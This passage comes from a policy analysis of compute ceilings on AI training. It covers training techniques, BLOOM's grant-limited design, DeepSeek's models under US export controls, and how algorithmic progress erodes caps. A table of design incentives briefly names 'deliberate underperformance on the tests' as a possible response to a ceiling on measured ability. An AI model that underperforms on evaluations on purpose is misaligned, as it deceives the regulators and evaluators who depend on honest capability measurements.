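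A ceiling on training FLOP would cover the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute it later uses to generate long answers. Aguirre's speed cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would apply to those answers, but it would hardly restrain a model the size of the one in the worked example. With 91 billion parameters, such a model could still process about 550 million tokens per second.

### Mixture-of-experts, low precision and distillation

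Developers have other ways to stretch a budget, and three techniques matter most for ceilings. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used all of them.

**Mixture-of-experts.** A standard, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into many separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer. Developers train the router and the experts together.

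In a mixture-of-experts model, training compute depends on the number of parameters active for each token. A model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, takes about as much compute per token as a dense model with 20 billion, but it has far more room to store what it learns. It usually won't match a dense model with 200 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that the advantage over dense models shrinks as models grow, but they add that the experiments used a fixed amount of data and may have understated the benefit.

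A mixture-of-experts model needs more memory than a dense model that uses the same compute. In 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters in the example alone need 400 gigabytes, enough to fill five 80-gigabyte chips. The dense model with 20 billion parameters fits on one. Tokens also have to travel between the chips that hold different experts, and the router may send most of them to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained. Developers usually correct for that with a penalty on uneven use. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore much more useful under a ceiling on FLOP than under a ceiling on the number of chips.

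**Low-precision arithmetic** makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations, and 8-bit numbers take up half the memory of 16-bit ones. This helps a developer with a limit on GPU-hours, chips or money, but not one with a limit on total FLOP, unless the rule counts an 8-bit operation as less than a 16-bit one.

Developers mix precisions, doing most of the multiplications in a short format and keeping sensitive steps, such as adding up many small adjustments, in a longer one. Rounding errors can build up, or a number can become too large for the format, and either can ruin a run. In early tests for BLOOM, a publicly funded model from 2022, developers trained a trial version with 104 billion parameters in a format called float16, and training broke down beyond recovery. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's own report, attributes the failure to the narrow range of numbers that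 float16 can hold. The final run used bfloat16, which also has 16 bits but gives up some precision for a much wider range, and the problem went away. The switch required newer chips than the ones used in the trials.

**Distillation** trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The developer first trains or obtains the teacher. The teacher processes a large amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. This gives the student more information than ordinary text, which contains only the one token that came next.

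Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. That figure excludes the teacher's own training, so a developer who trains a teacher only to produce one student uses more compute in total. Distillation is therefore worthwhile when the teacher has other uses or when the student will serve many customers.

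Distillation makes a ceiling's effect depend heavily on which compute officials count. According to Epoch AI, current rules typically include the student's training run and exclude the teacher's. The same problem arises with text that one model generates to train another. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget. The EU's AI Act counts that compute towards its threshold, but President Biden's executive order did not. If a cap excluded teachers' compute, any large model trained before the cap took effect would be very valuable, because its owner could keep using it to produce students that were stronger than their own FLOP counts suggested.

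### BLOOM and the million GPU-hours

BLOOM is an unusually well-documented example of a large model designed around a fixed grant. BigScience, a research workshop with more than a thousand participants, built it between May 2021 and mid-2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BigScience wanted an open model that could handle 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

The grant gave BigScience 18 weeks' exclusive use of 52 machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. BigScience set aside four machines as spares, which left 384 chips and 1,161,216 GPU-hours. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain how they chose a model to train with that time. They assumed that each chip would manage 100 trillion useful operations per second, about a third of its rated speed, and kept a margin for breakdowns. That gave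 them about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 23% more than the training budget of GPT-3.

The developers did not have enough compute to compare designs at full size, so they used models with 1.3 billion parameters and usually trained them on 112 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, one such run took about 1/450 of the final compute budget. They scored each model on 27 tasks, on which random guessing would average 33.3%.

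BigScience adopted ALiBi, a method of representing how far apart words are, because it scored 43.7% in tests, against 41.7% for the usual method. The tests of training text were less clear-cut. A varied mixture of books, papers, code and web pages scored about one point higher than OSCAR, a collection of web pages, but almost the same as C4, another web collection. Adding other languages lowered the score on English tasks from 41.7% to 38.6%, which BigScience accepted because the project's purpose was to build a multilingual model.

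In other cases the team overrode the scores. An extra step that stabilises training lowered the average score from 43.5% to 42.2%, but they kept it because very large models are prone to sudden failures and the grant covered only one full run. The switch to bfloat16 may have made this precaution unnecessary. They also rejected SwiGLU, a component that scored slightly better than the standard one, because it seemed to run more slowly. They later traced the slowdown to a layer width poorly suited to the chips, and recommended SwiGLU for future models. Such mistakes are easy to make on a fixed schedule, which leaves too little time to investigate every odd result.

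BigScience left out mixture-of-experts models because no widely used software could train them at that scale on the kind of chip it used. The team also could not be sure that its small tests would predict the behaviour of a model more than a hundred times larger. Other researchers had found that models start to behave differently above about 6.7 billion parameters.

To choose the size, Le Scao and colleagues fitted their own curve, which closely resembled Kaplan's. It gave a size of 392 billion parameters, trained on only 165 billion tokens. They treated that size as an upper limit because they wanted to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens, so that languages with little text would get enough training. Their budget then allowed 160 to 200 billion parameters. They timed 20 configurations and chose one with 176 billion parameters, partly because it ran 3% faster than a close alternative. Under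 a ceiling on FLOP, the extra speed would have saved time but would not have allowed more training.

BLOOM's training began on 11 March 2022, according to BigScience, and Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla results later that month. In response, the BLOOM team extended training from 341 billion tokens to 366 billion by repeating some of the text. Even so, the model got only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what the Chinchilla results recommended. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the run lasted 118 days and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours.

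Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge that Chinchilla's rule would have led them to about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. With the exponents used earlier, a model with the recommended proportions could have matched BLOOM's loss with about a third less training compute, and it would have needed less than a third as much compute to run. But BigScience had only about a third of a trillion tokens of text, and the team doubts that it could have found enough good multilingual text to follow the rule. It could have repeated the same text three times, but Hoffmann and colleagues had not tested repeated data, so BigScience could not have known how well that would work. The supply of data limited BLOOM's design at least as much as compute did.

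The million GPU-hours covered only the final run. The *BLOOM* report estimates that this run caused 37% of the carbon emissions from all of BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, while test runs, evaluation and other work caused 63%. If emissions are roughly proportional to compute, that other work used about 1.7 times as much compute as the final run. The estimate does not separate evaluation from test runs or give a figure for safety work. Training the finished model to follow instructions used another 13 billion tokens, less than 4% of the number used in pretraining.

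Preliminary work on this scale seems to be common. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites research in which preliminary runs made up at least half of a model's total footprint. Final runs took an even smaller share of research spending at the companies Denain and Wu studied. A grant or cap that allows only for the final run would therefore leave out most of what a developer needs to design the model well.

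Switzerland's Apertus, a publicly funded model released in September 2025, has very different proportions. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on Alps, a public supercomputer, using about 15 trillion tokens for each. By the 6ND formula, the larger version took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, sixteen times as much as BLOOM. Under the rule of 20, a model trained with that much compute would have about 230 billion parameters. The Swiss team chose a model less than a third of that size and trained it on more than 200 tokens per parameter. The smaller size makes it much easier for a university or a public agency to run.

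### Which designs each ceiling rewards

BigScience had a limited number of GPU-hours, so it looked for a design that ran fast on its chips. Limits on other quantities would favour other designs. Most of the entries below are inferences from how the techniques work, because no frontier developer has yet built a model under a legal ceiling.

| What the ceiling limits | Design changes it rewards | Basis |
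|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one training run | Chinchilla's proportions or a somewhat smaller model; mixture-of-experts; distillation, if the teacher doesn't count; longer reasoning in use | Inference |
| GPU-hours | Layer sizes that suit the chip; lower precision; fewer full-size tests | BLOOM for layer sizes and small tests; inference for the rest |
| Number of chips | Longer runs; lower precision; dense models that need less memory | Inference |
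| Training and use together | Small models trained for much longer; several model sizes for different tasks | Experiments by Roberts and colleagues below a billion parameters; inference at the frontier |
| Money | Cheaper chips; lower precision; smaller models if many people will use them | Calculations in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* for smaller models; inference for the rest |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | Smaller and fewer experiments; more reasoning in customers' use, which falls outside the cap | Inference |
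| Log-perplexity | Reasoning training and tools, which improve a model without lowering its score | Inference |
| Measured ability | Abilities that the tests miss; deliberate underperformance on the tests | Inference |

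## What have developers built when compute was scarce?

US export controls on AI chips are the closest thing so far to a compute ceiling imposed on frontier developers. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the fastest chips and the machines that make them. Chinese developers have had to design models around the chips they could get, while American developers could buy whatever the market supplied.

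The controls still differ from a ceiling because they limit the quality and number of chips that reach China, but not what a company does with them. A developer can therefore train a bigger model by running its chips for longer. Stockpiles also weaken the controls. Nvidia designed its H800 chip to comply with the 2022 rules, and when the US barred its sale to China a year later, Chinese companies kept the ones they had already bought.

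Some Chinese laboratories also get around the controls by relying on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented in foreign data centres, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. Chinese-made chips fill little of the remaining gap. An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, puts the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million training run

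The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and judged it comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800 GPUs. By the 6ND formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

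DeepSeek reports that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for the final stage. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

That figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek says it leaves out earlier research and test runs on designs and data. It also excludes salaries, because it is a price for chip time only. A cluster of 2,048 chips provides about 18 million GPU-hours a year, so the final run used less than a sixth of the cluster's annual capacity. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole effort would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in chip time. This estimate is rough at best, because DeepSeek has not published the total.

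The reported GPU-hours look believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's published size and predicts about 2.5 million, close to the reported number. The 6ND estimate implies that each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second, or 17% of the rated 8-bit speed of an H100, which is ordinary utilisation. DeepSeek saved compute by choosing a design that needed less of it, and the usual relation between size, data and compute still held.

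Some of that design was a direct response to the limits of the H800. For AI training, the H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, but H800s in the same machine exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism to work around the slower links. This common method splits each layer's calculations across several chips, which must then exchange data constantly.

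They also restricted the router, which sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers. The experts are spread over eight machines, and connections between machines are about four times slower than those inside one, so the router can choose experts on at most four machines for each token. The token crosses the slow network once for each machine, then travels over the fast internal links to the right chips. Even so, exchanging data would have taken about as long as calculating. The engineers therefore designed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while it sends and receives another.

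The network could have linked 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 because of what its engineers call "policy and regulatory constraints". To get more from each chip, the engineers did most multiplications with 8-bit numbers. The H800 loses accuracy when it adds up many 8-bit products, so after every 128 they moved the running total to another part of the chip, which adds in 32-bit precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

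V3 also compresses its record of the text it has already processed. The record takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so more of each chip's memory is free to serve other users. Any developer with many customers would want that, even without export controls.

### The V4 models and the move to Huawei

DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models on 24 April 2026 and an official version of the larger one on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis. The table uses figures from the V3 report and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on the new models. The compute estimates are calculated with the 6ND formula, using active parameters for N.

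| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active for each token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Estimated pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Longest text it can handle | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |

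DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about three times as much training compute as V3, which came out 16 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to five-fold a year, although data after early 2025 are sparse. At that rate, it would have grown more than six-fold in 16 months.

Reports conflict about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. ChinaTalk believes that DeepSeek still trained on Nvidia chips and prepared the models to run on Huawei's. DeepSeek reports testing its method for moving data between experts on both makes of chip,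 but that is far less than a full training run. DeepSeek probably did most of the training on Nvidia chips. By July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) had described further training of the V4 models on a Huawei system, but that stage normally takes far less compute than pretraining.

The move to Huawei chips seems to have delayed DeepSeek's V4 model. Unnamed sources told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in reporting translated by ChinaTalk, that V4 was late because DeepSeek had to adapt its training software to Ascend chips and because its internal decision-making changed. They also described a serious training failure in mid-2025. V4 handles only text, and according to the same reporting, DeepSeek postponed image and other multimodal generation because it lacked computing power and cash. DeepSeek's own report confirms only that the company is working on multimodal abilities.

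In its announcement, the company did blame a shortage of high-end chips for limiting how many requests V4-Pro could serve. It said the price should fall considerably once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume. V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much to use as V4-Flash.

The delay is poor evidence about chip shortages in general. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek was under more pressure than other Chinese laboratories to prove that Chinese chips were good enough, while its rivals kept using Nvidia's. A developer under an ordinary ceiling would have fewer GPU-hours but could keep using familiar chips and software.

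### Did scarcity cause the innovation?

DeepSeek's success led many people to argue that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and performed about as well as V3 or worse. They warn that the chips and several other factors also differed. Most of the gap comes from Meta's decision to build a dense model. By DeepSeek's figures, training Llama takes nearly ten times as many operations per token as training V3, and both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

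Laboratories with plenty of compute were using the same ideas. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion parameters. Training it took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). About 4% of its parameters are active for each token, compared with 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3. Researchers at Google had developed mixture-of-experts language models years earlier, and Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training. DeepSeek's achievement was to make these techniques work together in a very large model and to publish how it did so.

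Scarcity did not push every developer toward mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba faced the same export controls as DeepSeek but trained Qwen2.5-72B as a dense model. The Swiss team behind Apertus also chose a dense model and used about 6 million GPU-hours for the larger version, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 used.

In V4, DeepSeek removed the rule that limited each token to four machines and redesigned how it spread the work across chips. This suggests the rule was a workaround for slow links and had little value otherwise. DeepSeek kept mixture-of-experts and took compression further, and both are also useful to developers with plenty of chips. Scarcity probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers tackled first, but it explains much less about the techniques they shared with richer rivals.

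Finding efficient techniques also takes compute. Anthropic uses this point to argue for tighter controls, and although the company has an obvious commercial interest, DeepSeek's own trials support the point. To test its 8-bit training method, DeepSeek trained 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model with about 21 billion active parameters, each on roughly a trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the two runs together took about 8% as much compute as V3's pretraining. They tested only one technique at one model size, and a company with ten times the compute could run many more such trials.

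DeepSeek's leaders have described scarce compute as a problem, not an advantage. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on an intermediate model, the company attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to "fewer total training FLOPs" and planned to use more compute for pretraining. By April 2026 money had also become a problem, and DeepSeek was looking for outside investors.

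Part of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation of stronger models. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of collecting the outputs of US models on a large scale and training on them. Anthropic is a competitor asking for government action, so its account needs independent support. ChinaTalk's December estimate gives some, since it implies that borrowing of all kinds roughly halves the Chinese lag, but it doesn't isolate distillation. In its reports, DeepSeek describes distilling only its own models. It distilled reasoning from R1 into V3, and it distilled separate models trained for mathematics, coding and other subjects into V4.

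### What constrained developers put first

DeepSeek concentrated on text, code and mathematics, and then on long inputs. Long inputs matter even to a company short of chips, because models that reason at length or work through long tasks with tools produce a lot of text that they must then process. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute for each new token as V3.2 did, and a tenth of the memory. The Chinese company MiniMax also built its M1 model to handle a million tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $530,000.

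Reasoning is attractive to a constrained developer because further training can improve it with fairly little compute, while broad knowledge depends more on model size and the length of pretraining. DeepSeek said that V3.2 matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests but trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro in knowledge. V3.2 also typically needed more tokens to match Gemini's answer quality, and the extra compute this took with each use offset some of what DeepSeek had saved in training.

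Scarce compute had a greater effect on serving models at large scale. DeepSeek's limits on V4-Pro are one example. In another, a Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk complained that a shortage of inference compute had held back GLM-5.1, a strong model from Z.ai.

A developer's business seems to matter as much as its chip supply in deciding what it gives up. Kuaishou, which runs a short-video app, and MiniMax both released video generators in 2024 despite the chip controls. DeepSeek could easily put off video because Liang, its founder, had little interest in consumer products and wanted the company to pursue general AI.

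### Shortages at American laboratories

American laboratories have run short of compute too, mostly because demand grew faster than they could add chips. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Sam Altman said the company was "out of GPUs", and it offered the model first to subscribers on its most expensive plan. A month later OpenAI temporarily limited image generation in ChatGPT because so many people were using it.

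OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API partly because of the compute the model needed. At launch, it warned that it might not keep offering such a large model to outside developers while it was building future ones. In April 2025 it announced that API access would end in July and directed developers to GPT-4.1, which was much cheaper to run and did as well or better on many tasks. GPT-5's smaller final training run is weaker evidence of a shortage, because OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising at the time.

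In 2026 Anthropic was short of compute and restricted its customers' use at peak hours. It then relieved part of the shortage by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data centre. Epoch AI reports that the deal could cost up to $15 billion a year, and that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in 2026.

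In each of these cases, the shortage hurt customers through limits, delays or the loss of a model. Companies that are free to choose may well protect research when chips run short. A cap on the share of compute used for research would force them to restrict research instead, while a cap on total compute would leave the choice to them. Neither cap would let a company solve a shortage by renting more compute, as Anthropic did.

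### The lag behind the frontier

The most recent estimate, from ChinaTalk, is that Chinese developers trail the US by six to seven months. In April, DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind, based mainly on reasoning tests, but ChinaTalk thought at the time that the gap felt larger. V4-Pro solved 67% of 30 engineering tasks that DeepSeek chose from its own work, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. V4-Pro did less well on tests of general knowledge.

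V4-Pro led Chinese open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) when it came out, so these figures also roughly show how far open-weight models lagged at that time. Chinese models and open-weight models overlap only partly, though, because OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight and Anthropic notes that some Chinese laboratories now keep their best models closed.

Chinese developers have much less money than their American rivals as well as fewer chips, so the lag can't be attributed to the export controls alone. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek has also lost important researchers to richer Chinese companies such as Tencent and ByteDance. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips, these laboratories could not have bought as many as their American rivals.

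Other factors hide some of the controls' effect. Smuggled chips, foreign data centres and ideas borrowed from US models all help Chinese developers keep up, and a strictly enforced ceiling would remove at least some of that help. The lag could therefore understate or overstate the controls' effect, and there is no comparison group of Chinese laboratories with unrestricted access to chips to show which.

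## Does a ceiling slow capabilities or only redirect them?

A fixed compute ceiling becomes weaker every year because developers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer whose runs are capped at C FLOP has, after t years:

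effective compute = C × g^t

Effective compute therefore grows a hundredfold in ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years. The last column below shows how long it would be before a run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP could match what a run at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP can do today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Hundredfold growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
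| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 60, it falls by almost 30% a month, and a cap would be obsolete before most treaties could come into force.

### Why estimates of g differ

Researchers disagree about how quickly training is becoming more efficient, partly because they measure different things. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues looked at how well hundreds of language models predicted text, and found that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 times more efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead placed 179 models on a single scale, using their scores on 38 tests of ability. Its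 estimates of efficiency gains were higher, though broadly consistent with earlier work. Test scores also reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as training in reasoning, which a measure of text prediction mostly misses.

The gains from better algorithms are also hard to separate from the gains from bigger budgets, because newer models usually have both. One critic of the 22,000-fold figure argues that correcting for this might cut it by a factor of ten. That would lower the yearly gain over the eleven years only from about 2.5-fold to 2.0-fold.

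Model size matters more for ceilings. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in compute efficiency. They estimate that others described in the literature add less than another tenfold. For small models, the combined gain is therefore less than a hundredfold over the whole period, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

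Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the largest budgets of 2017, they estimated a gap of about 77 times. The switch to transformers and the later switch to Chinchilla's proportions made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale), and both give a larger gain to a developer with more compute.

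This is why a value of g measured while budgets were growing may be too high under a cap. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so each year developers got more out of ideas they already had. A cap would stop that part of the improvement. Developers would keep the gains they had already made at the capped size, and they could still find new ideas that work there.

This study extrapolates a long way. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 91 billion that a budget of 10^24 FLOP would suggest. It also covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. It gives good reason to doubt that a cap would erode at the historical rate, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate to use instead.

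### How much compute does an innovation take?

If researchers needed huge experiments to find better algorithms, a cap would itself slow the erosion. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. The innovations include new model designs, ways of preparing data, and methods for spreading training over many chips.

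For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the estimates. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, in trillions of operations per second. Some of the papers gave too little information.

| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Chip speed (trillion per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the tokens in a text at once | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
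| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Does the same calculation with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Splits a model's training data structures across chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

The draft treaty's cap on a single run is 25,000 times the compute estimated for the whole transformer paper, which used one machine with eight chips. A limit on FLOP would not have stopped the development of ZeRO, which required hardly any training, but a limit on hardware might have, because the work needed about six times the speed of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP, usually because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without a long training run.

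Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone, like US export controls on chips, are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The "half" figure is uncertain, partly because published papers leave out failed experiments and early exploration. They may also leave out later tests of whether an idea works in a large model, which can take far more compute than the original research. DeepSeek's trial of 8-bit training, for example, used roughly 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, thousands of times as much as the transformer paper. A developer under a strict cap could invent such a method but be unable to test whether it was reliable enough to use in an expensive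 run.

The list excludes post-training innovations and misses the private discoveries of companies such as OpenAI and Google. But researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so some innovations that used more compute than the cap allows might still have happened. Barnett's compute figures are a lower limit on what researchers used, and researchers might have managed with less.

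Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable. If a few ideas produced most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the result depends on whether the compute used to develop those few was above or below the ceiling. The transformer was well below it, but Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla was not, because training the final model alone took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Caps may matter more in the future. The FLOP used to develop innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year (excluding innovations that used almost none), and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Barnett projects that if these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might then slow progress. But the trends reflect how much compute researchers choose to use when it is plentiful, and they may not need all of it.

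### Gains that survive a cap on scale

Sanderson and colleagues divide algorithmic advances into two kinds. *Compute-independent* advances help small and large models by similar amounts. *Compute-dependent* advances do little for small models, or even harm them, and help large ones a great deal. The measure they use is compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new one

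They put the transformer in the compute-dependent group and estimate its gain at 20 to 50 times. In the original translation experiments, the best older model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, while a transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10^18. The compute-independent group includes FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, which encode word positions.

Sanderson and colleagues tested some of these methods by training small models at two sizes with nanoGPT, a simple open-source training program. The compute-independent methods together produced a gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about level with the baseline. This trend fits the theory, but the experiment did not reach the size at which those methods are expected to help.

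Results from small models seem to carry over reasonably well to larger ones for compute-independent advances. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 gained from extra compute at nearly the same rate, though they too tested only tiny models. Multiplying gains that were measured separately is less reliable. In their tests, a set of changes that should have produced a 21.7-fold gain produced only a 7.9-fold gain when combined.

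The two groups can also be hard to tell apart. Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, partly because of the hardware it needs, but Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that the method's advantage shrinks as models grow.

A gain of 3.5 times equals about 14 months of progress at g = 3. Developers have already taken this gain, since the methods are now standard. The experiment therefore shows that small budgets can produce useful advances, but not how many are left to find.

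### Redirection

A cap on pretraining gives developers a reason to improve their models in other ways. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Since then, reinforcement learning has become much more important. It raised the share of problems that DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved in a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model.

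A cap on pretraining alone would not cover the training behind that improvement. A cap on all training would cover it, but a developer could easily make room. Spending a fifth as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining would mean cutting pretraining by a sixth. By the exponents used earlier for Chinchilla-style models, the gap between the pretrained model's loss and its floor would then grow by about 3%. Most developers would accept that for a large gain in reasoning.

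Reasoning training can only partly replace pretraining, because it works well only on a strong pretrained model. Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed the compute used for pretraining. Once that happens, a cap on total training compute would limit reasoning too.

The usual compute count leaves out other methods. Developers train separate reward models to judge a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and current rules don't count the compute this takes. Developers also give finished models tools such as web search and a place to run code. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming without further training.

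Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would miss gains from reasoning at the time of use. He expected more companies to reach the frontier as a result, which would make it harder for regulators to rely on watching a few known leaders. He also thought pretraining might be running out of good data. That claim looks weaker now, because the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as in the years before. A developer that had to give up larger pretraining runs today would therefore lose more than Caputo's account implies.

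Longer reasoning also shifts the problem from training to inference. Barnett (2026) notes that a model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. However, if the dangerous abilities appear only after very long reasoning, a user might still need a large cluster, which a treaty like the one he proposes would already monitor.

### Why a limit on research compute can slow progress

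Developers need experiments to find better reasoning methods, as they do for pretraining methods. A cap on all research compute limits those experiments, unlike a cap on individual training runs, so it changes how quickly better methods erode the cap's effect on capabilities.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the effect with a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

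dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A does too. If E stops growing, A continues to rise but by a smaller percentage each year.

Suppose efficiency is improving threefold a year when a regulator freezes research compute. If g stays at 3, a hundredfold gain takes 4.2 years. Under this equation, it takes about 16 years if β is 0.5 and about 90 years if β is 1. Nobody knows β well enough to choose between these estimates, but assuming a constant g could greatly underestimate the time needed when research compute is frozen.

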